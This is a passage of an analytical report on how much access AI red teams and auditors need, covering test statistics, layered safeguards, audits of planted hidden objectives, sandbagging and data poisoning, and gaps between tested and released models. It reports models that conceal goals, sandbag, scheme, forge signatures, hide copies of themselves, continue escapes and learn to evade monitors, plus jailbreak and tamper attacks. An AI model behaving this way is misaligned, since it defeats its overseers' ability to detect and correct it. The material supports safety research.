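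Google made a stronger claim for black-box testing while lobbying the EU over its AI Act in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur's argument that code alone is inadequate supports Google's claim only in part, because it gives no reason to withhold code from someone who can also query the model.

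The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want auditors to work with the trained model, and Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough, for example because auditors can't learn a developer's intentions from it. Much of the remaining difference comes from the kind of audit each team has in mind.

Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. These rates are averages, so an auditor can estimate them from a representative sample of applicants without knowing how the tool works.

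A red team usually wants to know about a maximum. In Cen and Alur's notation, a system f complies with a rule if g(f) ≤ 0. To limit the worst-case harm over a set of inputs S, they define

g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) over S − η

where ℓ is the harm of an output and η is the most that the rule tolerates. One sufficiently harmful answer proves that the system breaks the rule. A thousand harmless answers don't prove compliance unless the auditor has tried all of S or can justify an assumption about the rest. Black-box access could therefore be adequate for a hiring audit and inadequate for deciding whether any prompt at all gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen.

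Cen and Alur also show why the burden of proof affects access. If auditors presume a system complies and have to prove otherwise, the developer has little incentive to give them evidence. If they presume it does not comply, the developer needs to provide enough evidence to change their minds. Similarly, a lab that can release a model unless testers find a flaw has less reason to help them search, apart from its own wish to find the flaw.

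### When finding nothing is informative

A clean result can still be good evidence, even though it isn't proof. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures its value by comparing how a test would turn out on an unsafe model and on an acceptable one. Let q1 be the probability that the test elicits harm from the unsafe model, and q0 the probability that it does so from the acceptable one. After n independent clean runs, the odds that the model is unsafe should be multiplied by

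Λ = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled campaign has a 0.9 chance of finding harm if the model is unsafe (q1) and a 0.1 chance if it is acceptable (q0). One campaign that finds no harm divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, which lowers a starting probability of 50% to 10%. If each prompt on a fixed list produces harm one time in a thousand with an unsafe model and half as often with an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide the same evidence.

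Better access is valuable in this framework if it widens the gap between q1 and q0. If it raises both to 0.9, the team will usually succeed, but the result won't help it distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

To measure q1, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to have the flaw they are looking for. Kaur writes that labs routinely build suitable models, but almost none report how often their tests catch the flaw. Even a good control can mislead testers if the real model detects that it is being tested and the control doesn't. The next section describes an experiment with a positive control, in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it.

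Testers can also overstate their evidence by counting prompts that aren't independent as separate trials. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start afresh.

### Why testers need safeguards separately and together

Suppose a lab has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests and added a classifier that reads each incoming message. On some large set of attacks, the model fails to refuse 10% and the classifier misses 2%. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both.

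If the failures are independent, the overall success rate is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 0.2%. A team that makes 500 independent attempts against the complete system will find nothing with probability

0.998^500 ≈ 0.37

The team therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of reporting that no attack worked. It would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The team learns much more about each layer by testing them separately. In 500 attempts against each layer, it can expect about 50 attacks to beat the refusals and about 10 to get past the classifier. The chance that none would get past the classifier is 0.004%.

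But the team can't multiply the two failure rates, because the failures may not be independent. If every attack that the classifier misses also beats the refusals, the true success rate is 2%, ten times the product. This could happen if the lab trained both safeguards on similar examples, so that both fail on requests in an obscure code. The classifier might instead catch most of the attacks that beat the refusals, such as elaborate role-play, so that few or none get past both. The separate rates are consistent with any success rate from 0% to 2%.

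The end-to-end test narrows that range. The rule of three, a standard approximation, gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the success rate after n independent attempts with no successes. For 500 attempts the bound is 0.6%, so complete overlap is very unlikely, but a rate of 0.2% is still possible.

A more efficient test combines the two approaches. The team turns the classifier off, collects 50 attacks that beat the model's refusals, then turns it back on and repeats them. About one of the 50 should get through if the classifier and the refusals fail independently, and about ten if their failures overlap completely. The team needs to be able to switch the classifier on and off, or at least see its decisions. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes classifier scores and details of how the safeguards work.

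In a real campaign, "10% of attacks" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies who is attacking and how. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) therefore treats attack success rates as measurements only in relation to a stated threat model. The 500 attempts are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose they consist of 50 templates with ten variations each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. Kaur's correction divides 500 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 263 independent attempts. The chance of finding nothing then rises from 37% to roughly 59%. The correction is approximate, but it shows how a large number of prompts can make a test look more thorough than it was.

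### What each item of training information is for

Documents about training can help testers decide what to try and how much to trust a result, but Cen and Alur argue that they can't establish how the finished model behaves. Some documents are essential for one test and almost useless for another.

Testers who use a fixed set of questions need to know whether those questions were in the model's training data. Suppose 60 of a test's 200 questions were in the data, along with their answers. The model gets those 60 right and half of the other 140, for a score of 65%, though it would score only 50% on new questions. The leak makes the model look more capable than it is. If the questions test refusals instead, and the lab trained the model to refuse those exact prompts, the leak makes the model look safer than it is. The lab could help without showing anyone the data by searching it for the testers'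 questions. A red team that writes new attacks as it goes needs this search much less.

Knowing what data the lab filtered out of training helps a tester explain why a model performs poorly. If a model gives a biologist bad advice about viruses, it may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it. A lack of knowledge is more plausible if the lab removed virology papers from the training data. The biologist can then check whether the model improves when given the missing papers, for example through a search tool. A tester who wants to know whether the lab bans abusive accounts doesn't need this information.

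Charnock and colleagues distinguish three increasingly detailed levels of information about training data, from a list of excluded topics, to estimates of how much dangerous material got past the filters, to a breakdown of the data that evaluators can query. In January 2026, they found no sign that any frontier company had gone beyond the first level. Public documents don't supply the missing detail. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes the data in about as general terms as the company used for Astra, so a biologist could not tell whether OpenAI had removed any virology papers.

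Information about rewards and training environments is most useful when testers suspect a model of cheating or deception. For example, a monitor might catch a model cheating 100 times in a week. The lab then penalises the model in training whenever the monitor catches it, and a month later the monitor catches it only five times in a week. The model may be cheating less, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Testers who know how the penalty worked can check with a different monitor that wasn't used in training.

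METR raised this concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wanted assurance that further training would not just make models better at evading the monitoring system. It concluded that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not provide that assurance, because the question requires deep access to internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes an analysis of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. A tester who only wants to measure the model's knowledge of virology usually doesn't need the details of its rewards.

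Testers also need to know whether the lab trained on the chain of thought. If it penalised suspicious reasoning, the model may have learned to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing what it does. An innocent chain of thought would then be weak evidence of good behaviour. A yes-or-no answer from the lab reveals little about how to build a model, but it affects how much weight testers should give to every transcript they read. The answer matters far less to testers trying to get prompts past a classifier, because they can judge success from the final answers.

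METR has relied on answers of this kind. For GPT-5, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", which made METR (2025) more confident that its results were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on the model's reasoning and partly on what OpenAI told it about matters such as "training pressures". Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators often can't verify what companies tell them. A conclusion based on such answers is only as reliable as the answers, which is one reason to let some evaluators inspect the training records.

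Information about compute, the amount of calculation used in training, helps testers make forecasts. METR extrapolated trends over the next six months and judged that developing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max further would pose low risk if those trends held. It could not rule out a break in the trend, for example from an especially large increase in compute. If OpenAI had told METR that it planned such an increase, METR would have had reason to trust the extrapolation less. Testers of an early checkpoint could also use compute figures to work out how much training remains.

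The parameter count is less useful to most red teams. It helps people who plan to fine-tune a model or study its internal activity work out how much hardware they need. People who write jailbreaks would probably try much the same prompts on a model with 200 billion parameters as on one with 2 trillion, so withholding the number does little harm to their tests. Investigators of deception, however, lose much of what they need to interpret their results if a lab tells them nothing about the rewards it used in training.

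### Attacks that outsiders could not find

One objection to privileged access is that it makes the test unrealistic. Ordinary attackers can't read classifier scores or compute a commercial model's gradients. A red team that can do both may find attacks that nobody else would discover, and the lab may spend time on these while neglecting the simpler attacks that criminals use.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) offers a good reason to give red teams extra advantages, which is that attackers may put in much more effort than they do. Ten testers who work eight hours a day for two working weeks have 800 hours. If 5,000 people each spend an hour attacking the model after its release, they spend more than six times as long. Information that helps the testers find weaknesses faster can make up for some of the difference.

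Attackers can also use white-box methods against black-box systems. Casper and colleagues cite attacks that researchers developed on open-source models, whose gradients they could compute, and then used successfully on GPT-4 and Claude 2. They argue that white-box tests are better at finding problems even in a system that users can only access as a black box. Attackers may also get more than black-box access, since weights may leak and some companies let customers fine-tune their models.

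The objection still applies when someone treats a success that relied on privileged access as an estimate of real-world risk. Testers who can fine-tune a model may be able to remove the refusals from almost any version of it. In Kaur's terms, q1 and q0 are then both high, so the testers' success is poor evidence about whether the safeguards would stop an ordinary user. The same experiment would be highly relevant if the lab planned to publish the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that researchers need to do more work to relate the difficulty of an attack to overall risk.

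Testers can deal with much of this by repeating each successful attack from an ordinary account against the production configuration. If the attack works there, it matters little that they found it with privileged access. If it fails, the lab has still learned about a weakness in one layer, but shouldn't count the attack as one that works on the product.

### The effect of a briefing on the search

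Another objection is that information can narrow the testers' search. Testers who receive a list of the lab's main concerns may spend all their time on that list. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the instructions red-teamers receive can significantly influence their results, including which risks they cover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends separating the red team from the people who develop the safeguards, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. A long briefing from those developers could pass some of their blind spots on to the red team.

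The claim that information can't make the best strategy worse assumes that testers can ignore what they read, and people often can't. Testers who have been told that the model's weak point is role-play may find it hard to search as if they didn't know.

Casper and colleagues think internal findings can widen the search, because testers who know what the lab has already tried can concentrate on complementary tests. Without that knowledge, an outside team may spend its week rediscovering old problems. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the briefing contains. Testers can learn where to look from a list of priorities, but with a record of completed tests they can also see what the lab has neglected.

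The lab can get some of both benefits if the team starts without a briefing and receives the documents later. The briefing has to come second because testers can't forget it. The lab can also use the unbriefed stage to make a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the lab already knows of 30 flaws, and the unbriefed team finds 12, of which 9 are on the lab's list. If the team's discoveries are independent of the lab's, the lab has found about three-quarters of all the flaws, which implies a total of about 40. Together they have found 33, so about 7 remain. The real number is probably higher, because the lab and the team are both more likely to find the easy ones.

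## Controlled experiments: does more access change what testers find?

To study how much access helps testers, researchers usually train a fault into a model as a positive control. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. Testers who haven't been told about the fault then look for it, and the researchers score their answers.

### A hidden objective and four teams

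Several later experiments build on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model to please the reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during training, whether or not this served the user. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

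Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *The Model Organism Lottery* that one way teams identified the objective was by inspecting the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often label. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that simply asking the model about its goals never worked under realistic conditions.

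The exercise shows that testers can uncover an objective that a model conceals, and that access to its internals can help. But four teams are too few to show how much the access mattered. Even if all four had been equally likely to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that the team with less access would be the one that did, and teams also differ in skill. The exercise also included no models without a hidden objective, so the teams had to identify the objective but not decide whether one existed.

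### Widening one team's access

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) kept the testers the same and changed what they were allowed to do. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two sides. The red team built five models. Two sandbagged, scoring badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

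The blue team of three or four people had the weights of all five models. For the first 160 person-hours, it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The team classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models and wrote that only Cedar, a sandbagger, was fit for deployment.

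The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct worked answer raised its scores sharply, and the team's estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one of the honest models. But it became less suspicious of Oak, the sandbagger it had caught earlier, and finished with two correct answers out of five, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

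Fine-tuning access was more useful than that score suggests. The team ran out of time before it could fine-tune Oak on the hacking test where Oak sandbagged, and Taylor and colleagues later found that this fine-tuning would probably have exposed the sandbagging. The probes had pointed to one sandbagger in the first phase, but the team didn't rely on them because they also raised false alarms.

With only one team, the effect of fine-tuning can't be separated from the effect of 80 more hours of work. Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

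The game's rules also barred the blue team from working out which public model each test model came from, because it could then have compared the two models' scores. One honest model, Yew, was a copy of a small Llama model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing, to inflate its parameter count. The blue team put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, an error that one line of documentation about its origin would probably have prevented.

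Fine-tuning may also help testers find other hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a limited set of a model's parameters on a small, fixed dataset brought out planted behaviours, even when the tester didn't know what triggered them. The paper leaves comparison with other auditing methods to future work.

### Altering the model to find what prompts miss

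In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a fixed set of automated attacks instead of human teams, which removes differences in skill. They studied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a body of knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. Saving eight checkpoints for each method and adding one public model gave them 65 models to attack.

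Five of their attacks changed only the prompt. The other six altered the model, for example by fine-tuning it or disturbing its internal activity. They measured success with a multiple-choice biology test on which the original model scored 70% and guessing would score about 25%. These are the results for the best checkpoint from four of the methods:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack that altered the model |
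|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Short fine-tuning runs, with at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights, restored most of the knowledge that Representation Rerouting had seemed to remove. A black-box tester could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Some of the examples were biology papers, which may have taught the model a little, but so few are unlikely to account for a 40-point gain. Only Tamper Attack Resistance withstood this fine-tuning well, and models trained that way often had difficulty writing fluently.

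On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own prompt attack, which the other authors couldn't see. On 60 of the 65 models, fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack.

By these counts, fine-tuning usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompting can achieve, but the estimate can be far too high. For Representation Rerouting, the best prompt attack gained two points, while the best attack on the model itself gained 40. The larger figure is the relevant one for a company that releases the weights, because outsiders can then attack the model itself. For a company that sells access through an API, the 40-point gain shows that the knowledge is still in the model, but not whether any prompt can reach it.

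Milder changes better predicted which models would be vulnerable to prompts. Fine-tuning on harmless text and pruning, which deletes some of the weights, both correlated with the success of prompt attacks, though less strongly with the institute's attack. Che and colleagues also tried to predict each model's worst result under prompting from its results under other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose modestly, from 0.77 using prompt attacks alone to 0.83 when they included attacks that altered the model.

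They repeated the exercise on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation. All the models in the study derive from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and none had the classifiers or account monitoring of a commercial product. The study makes a good case for giving some testers fine-tuning access when a lab claims to have removed a capability. It doesn't test whether human red-teamers would find more jailbreaks with the same access.

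### When black-box tools did better

AuditBench is the broadest comparison of auditing tools among these experiments, and white-box tools did not perform best in it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. In each run, it questioned the model and made ten guesses at the behaviour.

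With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best sets of tools were all black-box, and each used a helper model to produce varied prompts. Success rose to 58.0% when the helper wrote many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. It was 53.2% when the target wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when the target was given the first words of its answer. Without a helper, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat.

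White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour with fictional documents and used the weaker of two methods to train the model not to confess. With the stronger method, the tools lowered the rate by between three and four points. One white-box technique, which pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up.

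The investigator often used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could use plain-text continuation without a helper, it never did. In other cases the sparse autoencoder found features related to the planted behaviour, but the investigator failed to interpret them. A person who works on interpretability every day might do much better. The scoring was also generous, because nine wrong guesses were not penalised if the tenth was right, and every model had a planted behaviour.

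"Black-box" access in AuditBench also includes more than many outside testers get. A chat window doesn't let testers write the start of the model's answer or have the model continue the user's message. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also classes these options as black-box, but calls them non-standard. A lab that offers only a chat window therefore withholds the tools that did best in AuditBench, even though it could provide them without sharing the weights.

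Cywiński and colleagues reached a similar result with simpler secrets. They trained models to act on a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying they knew it. A small AI auditor tried to guess the secret. Supplying the start of the model's answer, or having the model write the user's next message, let the auditor guess correctly more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. White-box tools usually helped, but less. In the third setting, where the secret was a single word, hardly any method worked when the auditor asked the model directly.

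Two exercises at Anthropic also suggest that auditors can discover a lot by questioning a model, though neither compares levels of access. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations with test models in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before release. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. Kaur recommends this kind of positive control, but the saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behaviour, so the audit might miss one that does.

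### Planted faults can flatter white-box tools

White-box tools may look better in these experiments than they would in practice. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models on the secret alone. This biased the models' internal activity so obviously that white-box tools became unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. They fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat data.

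Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models of about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed a given quirk about equally often. The training method still made a large difference to how easily four white-box tools could detect the quirk. Quirks were generally by far the hardest to find when a model had picked them up by imitating another model's answers. Among the other methods, they were often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's normal post-training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise.

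*How to train your model organism* (2026) also finds a correlation between measures of how realistic a planted fault is and how easy the model is to audit, but doesn't claim that one causes the other. A team's success on one model organism, including the one Marks and colleagues built, is therefore weak evidence of how the team would do on a production model.

Researchers can avoid the problem by studying faults that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched ordinary transcripts for strange behaviour and tested its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30.

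They then asked an AI predictor whether a given edit would change a behaviour. The predictor always saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity. In earlier work, all three kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted faults, but none improved the predictions here. Changing the predictor or tuning the tools overnight made no difference.

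This result is evidence against assuming that white-box tools will work as well on natural faults. But the task was to predict the effect of an edit, which is different from finding an unknown fault, and the transcript often contained good clues. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictor from altering the model, because altering it would have come close to running the experiment. Their result therefore doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which gave the best results of any form of deeper access in the other experiments.

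### What happens when testers know more

Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditor knew, while most of these studies vary the tools. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. The models did this only when the user showed signs of extreme views favouring that politician, and otherwise behaved normally. The planted behaviour appeared in about 70% of suitable conversations.

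Lamerton and Roger tested whether five black-box techniques could detect a model's secret loyalty to a politician when the auditor had different amounts of information. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, it knew to look for a secret loyalty, and at the third, it also knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. The techniques detected nothing at any of these levels. When Lamerton and Roger instead told the auditor which politician the model favoured, the best technique detected the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, and many of the others still found nothing.

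Each of these rates comes from only 30 attempts, so by the rule of three from the previous section, an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 10%. Still, knowing the trigger didn't help at all, while knowing the politician helped a little, so a tester can have accurate, relevant information and still not know what to ask.

The politician's name is also part of what testers are trying to find. A lab worried about secret loyalties wouldn't know the name, so it couldn't include it in a briefing. It would have the training data, which turned out to be much more useful. Lamerton and Roger made versions of the training set in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the examples were poisoned to teach the loyalty. They drew 100 examples at random from each version and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each example was.

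At the highest level of poisoning, five of the seven examples that the monitor gave its top rating were poisoned, and at the lowest level, one of three was. A random sample of 100 examples at the lowest level would contain only about three poisoned ones, so the monitor gave roughly a third of them its top rating. An investigator who read only the three flagged conversations would have seen the politician's name and the behaviour together. No black-box technique had revealed the name or the behaviour to an auditor who started without knowing either.

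This is the best evidence here for giving testers access to training data, but the test was easy because the poisoned examples openly encouraged violence, which a monitor looking for concerning text could readily spot. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers could craft data that looks innocent and still teaches the behaviour. A fault caused by badly designed rewards might not appear in any single example. Lamerton and Roger didn't try white-box tools on these models, so the experiment can't show whether data or weights would be more useful.

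### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only access while giving similar teams equal time on the same production model. A better experiment would start with copies of a production model. The lab would plant ten faults by mixing them into normal post-training, and leave some copies without planted faults to measure false alarms. It would group testers by experience and randomly assign people from each group to teams, so that no condition got all the most experienced testers. Half the teams would have API access, including the non-standard options from AuditBench, and the other half would have the same access plus the weights on the lab's servers. Within each half, some teams would get a page of instructions and others would get the training data and a full account of the training. Every team would have the same number of hours, including time to learn the tools.

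The number of teams matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose teams with API access find 40% of the faults and teams with the weights find 70%. If each team looked for a single fault, the lab would need about 42 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each team looked for ten faults, and the correlation between results from the same team was 0.2, each team would count as about 3.6 independent trials under Kaur's correction, and 12 teams in each group would be enough.

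The same 24 teams could test the effect of documentation, with six teams in each combination of access and documents, as long as the value of the documents doesn't depend much on whether a team has the weights. If each team worked for 240 person-hours, as the blue team did in the final sandbagging game, the total would be 5,760 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. The lab would also have to let all 24 teams see copies of a production model and give half of them its training records. It could run a cheaper pilot with AI investigators first, but AuditBench suggests that they might fail because they can't use the access.

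## Comparisons between versions: when the tested model is not the released one

Labs sometimes give evaluators one version of a model and release another. If someone runs the same tests on both, the difference in results roughly shows how much the choice of version mattered.

### An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, to test an early snapshot. Apollo put the model in simulated workplaces where it could reach a goal by scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge. In some tests, Apollo used a "strong nudge", giving the model a goal in the prompt and telling it that nothing else mattered. Without the nudge, the prompt only stated the goal or, in one task, included no goal.

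The snapshot schemed more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before. In the most extreme run, it forged a legal commitment with fake signatures, hid backup copies of itself and wrote scripts to restore them. The scripts contained errors and probably wouldn't have worked. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes this advice. Anthropic thought most of Apollo's findings arose because the snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts. While investigating the problem, it found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. It restored the dataset, made several other changes to the training and released the model. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version, but based on its own similar scenarios, it expected the model to behave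 roughly like other deployed models.

Apollo Research later ran the tests on the released model and reported the results in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. The released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot without a nudge, but the rate did not change significantly with a strong nudge. Even the reduced rate was higher than that of any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, so Anthropic's expectation was too optimistic, at least compared with its own earlier models.

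The pattern is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation. If the snapshot schemed mainly because it deferred to its prompt, the fix should have helped most where the prompt's instructions were strongest. One possible reason it didn't is that Anthropic had trained the model to resist harmful instructions, whereas Apollo's prompts could contain benign goals, such as promoting renewable energy.

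The overall rate also hides how much the results changed on individual tasks. With a strong nudge, the released model did better than the snapshot on four tasks and worse on three. A lab that repeated only one of the seven tasks could have concluded that its fix had worked or that it had backfired, depending on which task it chose.

When Apollo Research interpreted the original results, it didn't know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot, which safeguards Anthropic had already applied, or which it would add before release. Apollo later described its advice as a cautious judgement that it was still unsure about. It would now recommend investigating where the scheming came from and doing more safety training before deployment. Knowing about the missing dataset would have given Apollo an obvious place to start investigating, though Anthropic may not have known about it yet either.

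In the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a contributor praised the system card overall but found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final version. That criticism seems fair, since Apollo had already built the tests and its advice was about as negative as an evaluator's can be.

### OpenAI's "nearly identical" checkpoints

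In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources also objected to OpenAI testing checkpoints that it then continued to develop. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes a former technical employee who called it "bad practice" to evaluate one model and release another. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

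The Opus 4 case doesn't refute OpenAI's reply, because Apollo tested an early snapshot and OpenAI may have meant checkpoints from the last few days of training. But a claim that two checkpoints are "nearly identical" needs to specify a measure, because they can score within a point of each other on a general knowledge test and still differ in how often they help with a cyberattack, especially if the lab spent those last days on safety training. OpenAI could have supported its claim by running a sample of the safety tests on both versions and publishing the differences.

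OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models for dangerous tasks to see what a determined user could get them to do, but according to the same report, it had done so only with older, less capable models. A result for GPT-4o doesn't show what o1 or o3-mini could do after the same training, since they are different models and not just different checkpoints of GPT-4o.

### The case for testing early

Testing an early version leaves the lab time to fix what testers find. For example, red-teamers found that users could get sexual images from DALL-E with "visual synonyms", which are prompts for something innocent that looks like the banned content. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before deployment.

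ControlPlane's *OpenAI*, a security consultancy's account of its employee's work as a tester, describes a similar process for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. After early attacks succeeded, OpenAI built a monitor to detect malicious instructions hidden in web pages. After improvements, the monitor caught 99% of a set of 77 attacks, up from 79%, though it might do worse against new ones.

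Anthropic found one fault in Claude Opus 4 early enough to largely fix it before release, and another too late. An early checkpoint sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's own research papers. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 published transcripts in the pretraining data and largely eliminated it with a targeted dataset. Snapshots of the model also tended to continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if they were told in the prompt that they had already begun one. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model.

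Early tests are therefore worth having, but every fix changes the model, so they don't make up for the lack of a later one.

Anthropic tested many snapshots of Claude Opus 4 for dangerous capabilities, including helpful-only ones, as well as the release candidate. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in hacking. Anthropic compiled the scores from all the snapshots into a report for its decision-makers, which protects against underestimating capabilities if the final version happens to score poorly. This approach works less well for behaviour such as deception, where a high rate in one snapshot may come from a fault that the lab has since fixed.

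### The Llama 4 that topped a leaderboard

The tested version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick looked better than the released one. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into scores like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. In its April 2025 launch announcement for Maverick, reproduced in Willison (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417, but that score was for "an experimental chat version".

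The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta first submitted to LMArena was customised to win people's votes and was not the one people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on, said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its rules. It then tested the released version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place.

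In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the name. Meta said it experimented with all sorts of versions. But few people who saw the score would have realised that it came from a different model than the one Meta released.

This was a popularity contest, but a lab could make the same mistake in a safety test by giving testers a version with unusually strict refusals, then loosening the refusals before release because users complained. An accurate version name would let a careful reader notice the switch, but the reader still wouldn't know how often the released model refuses.

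### One model, two scores

A score can change just as much when the weights stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. The harness sends the model each new state of the game and passes back its move. In September 2026, the organisation behind the benchmark ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. These are the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

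| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

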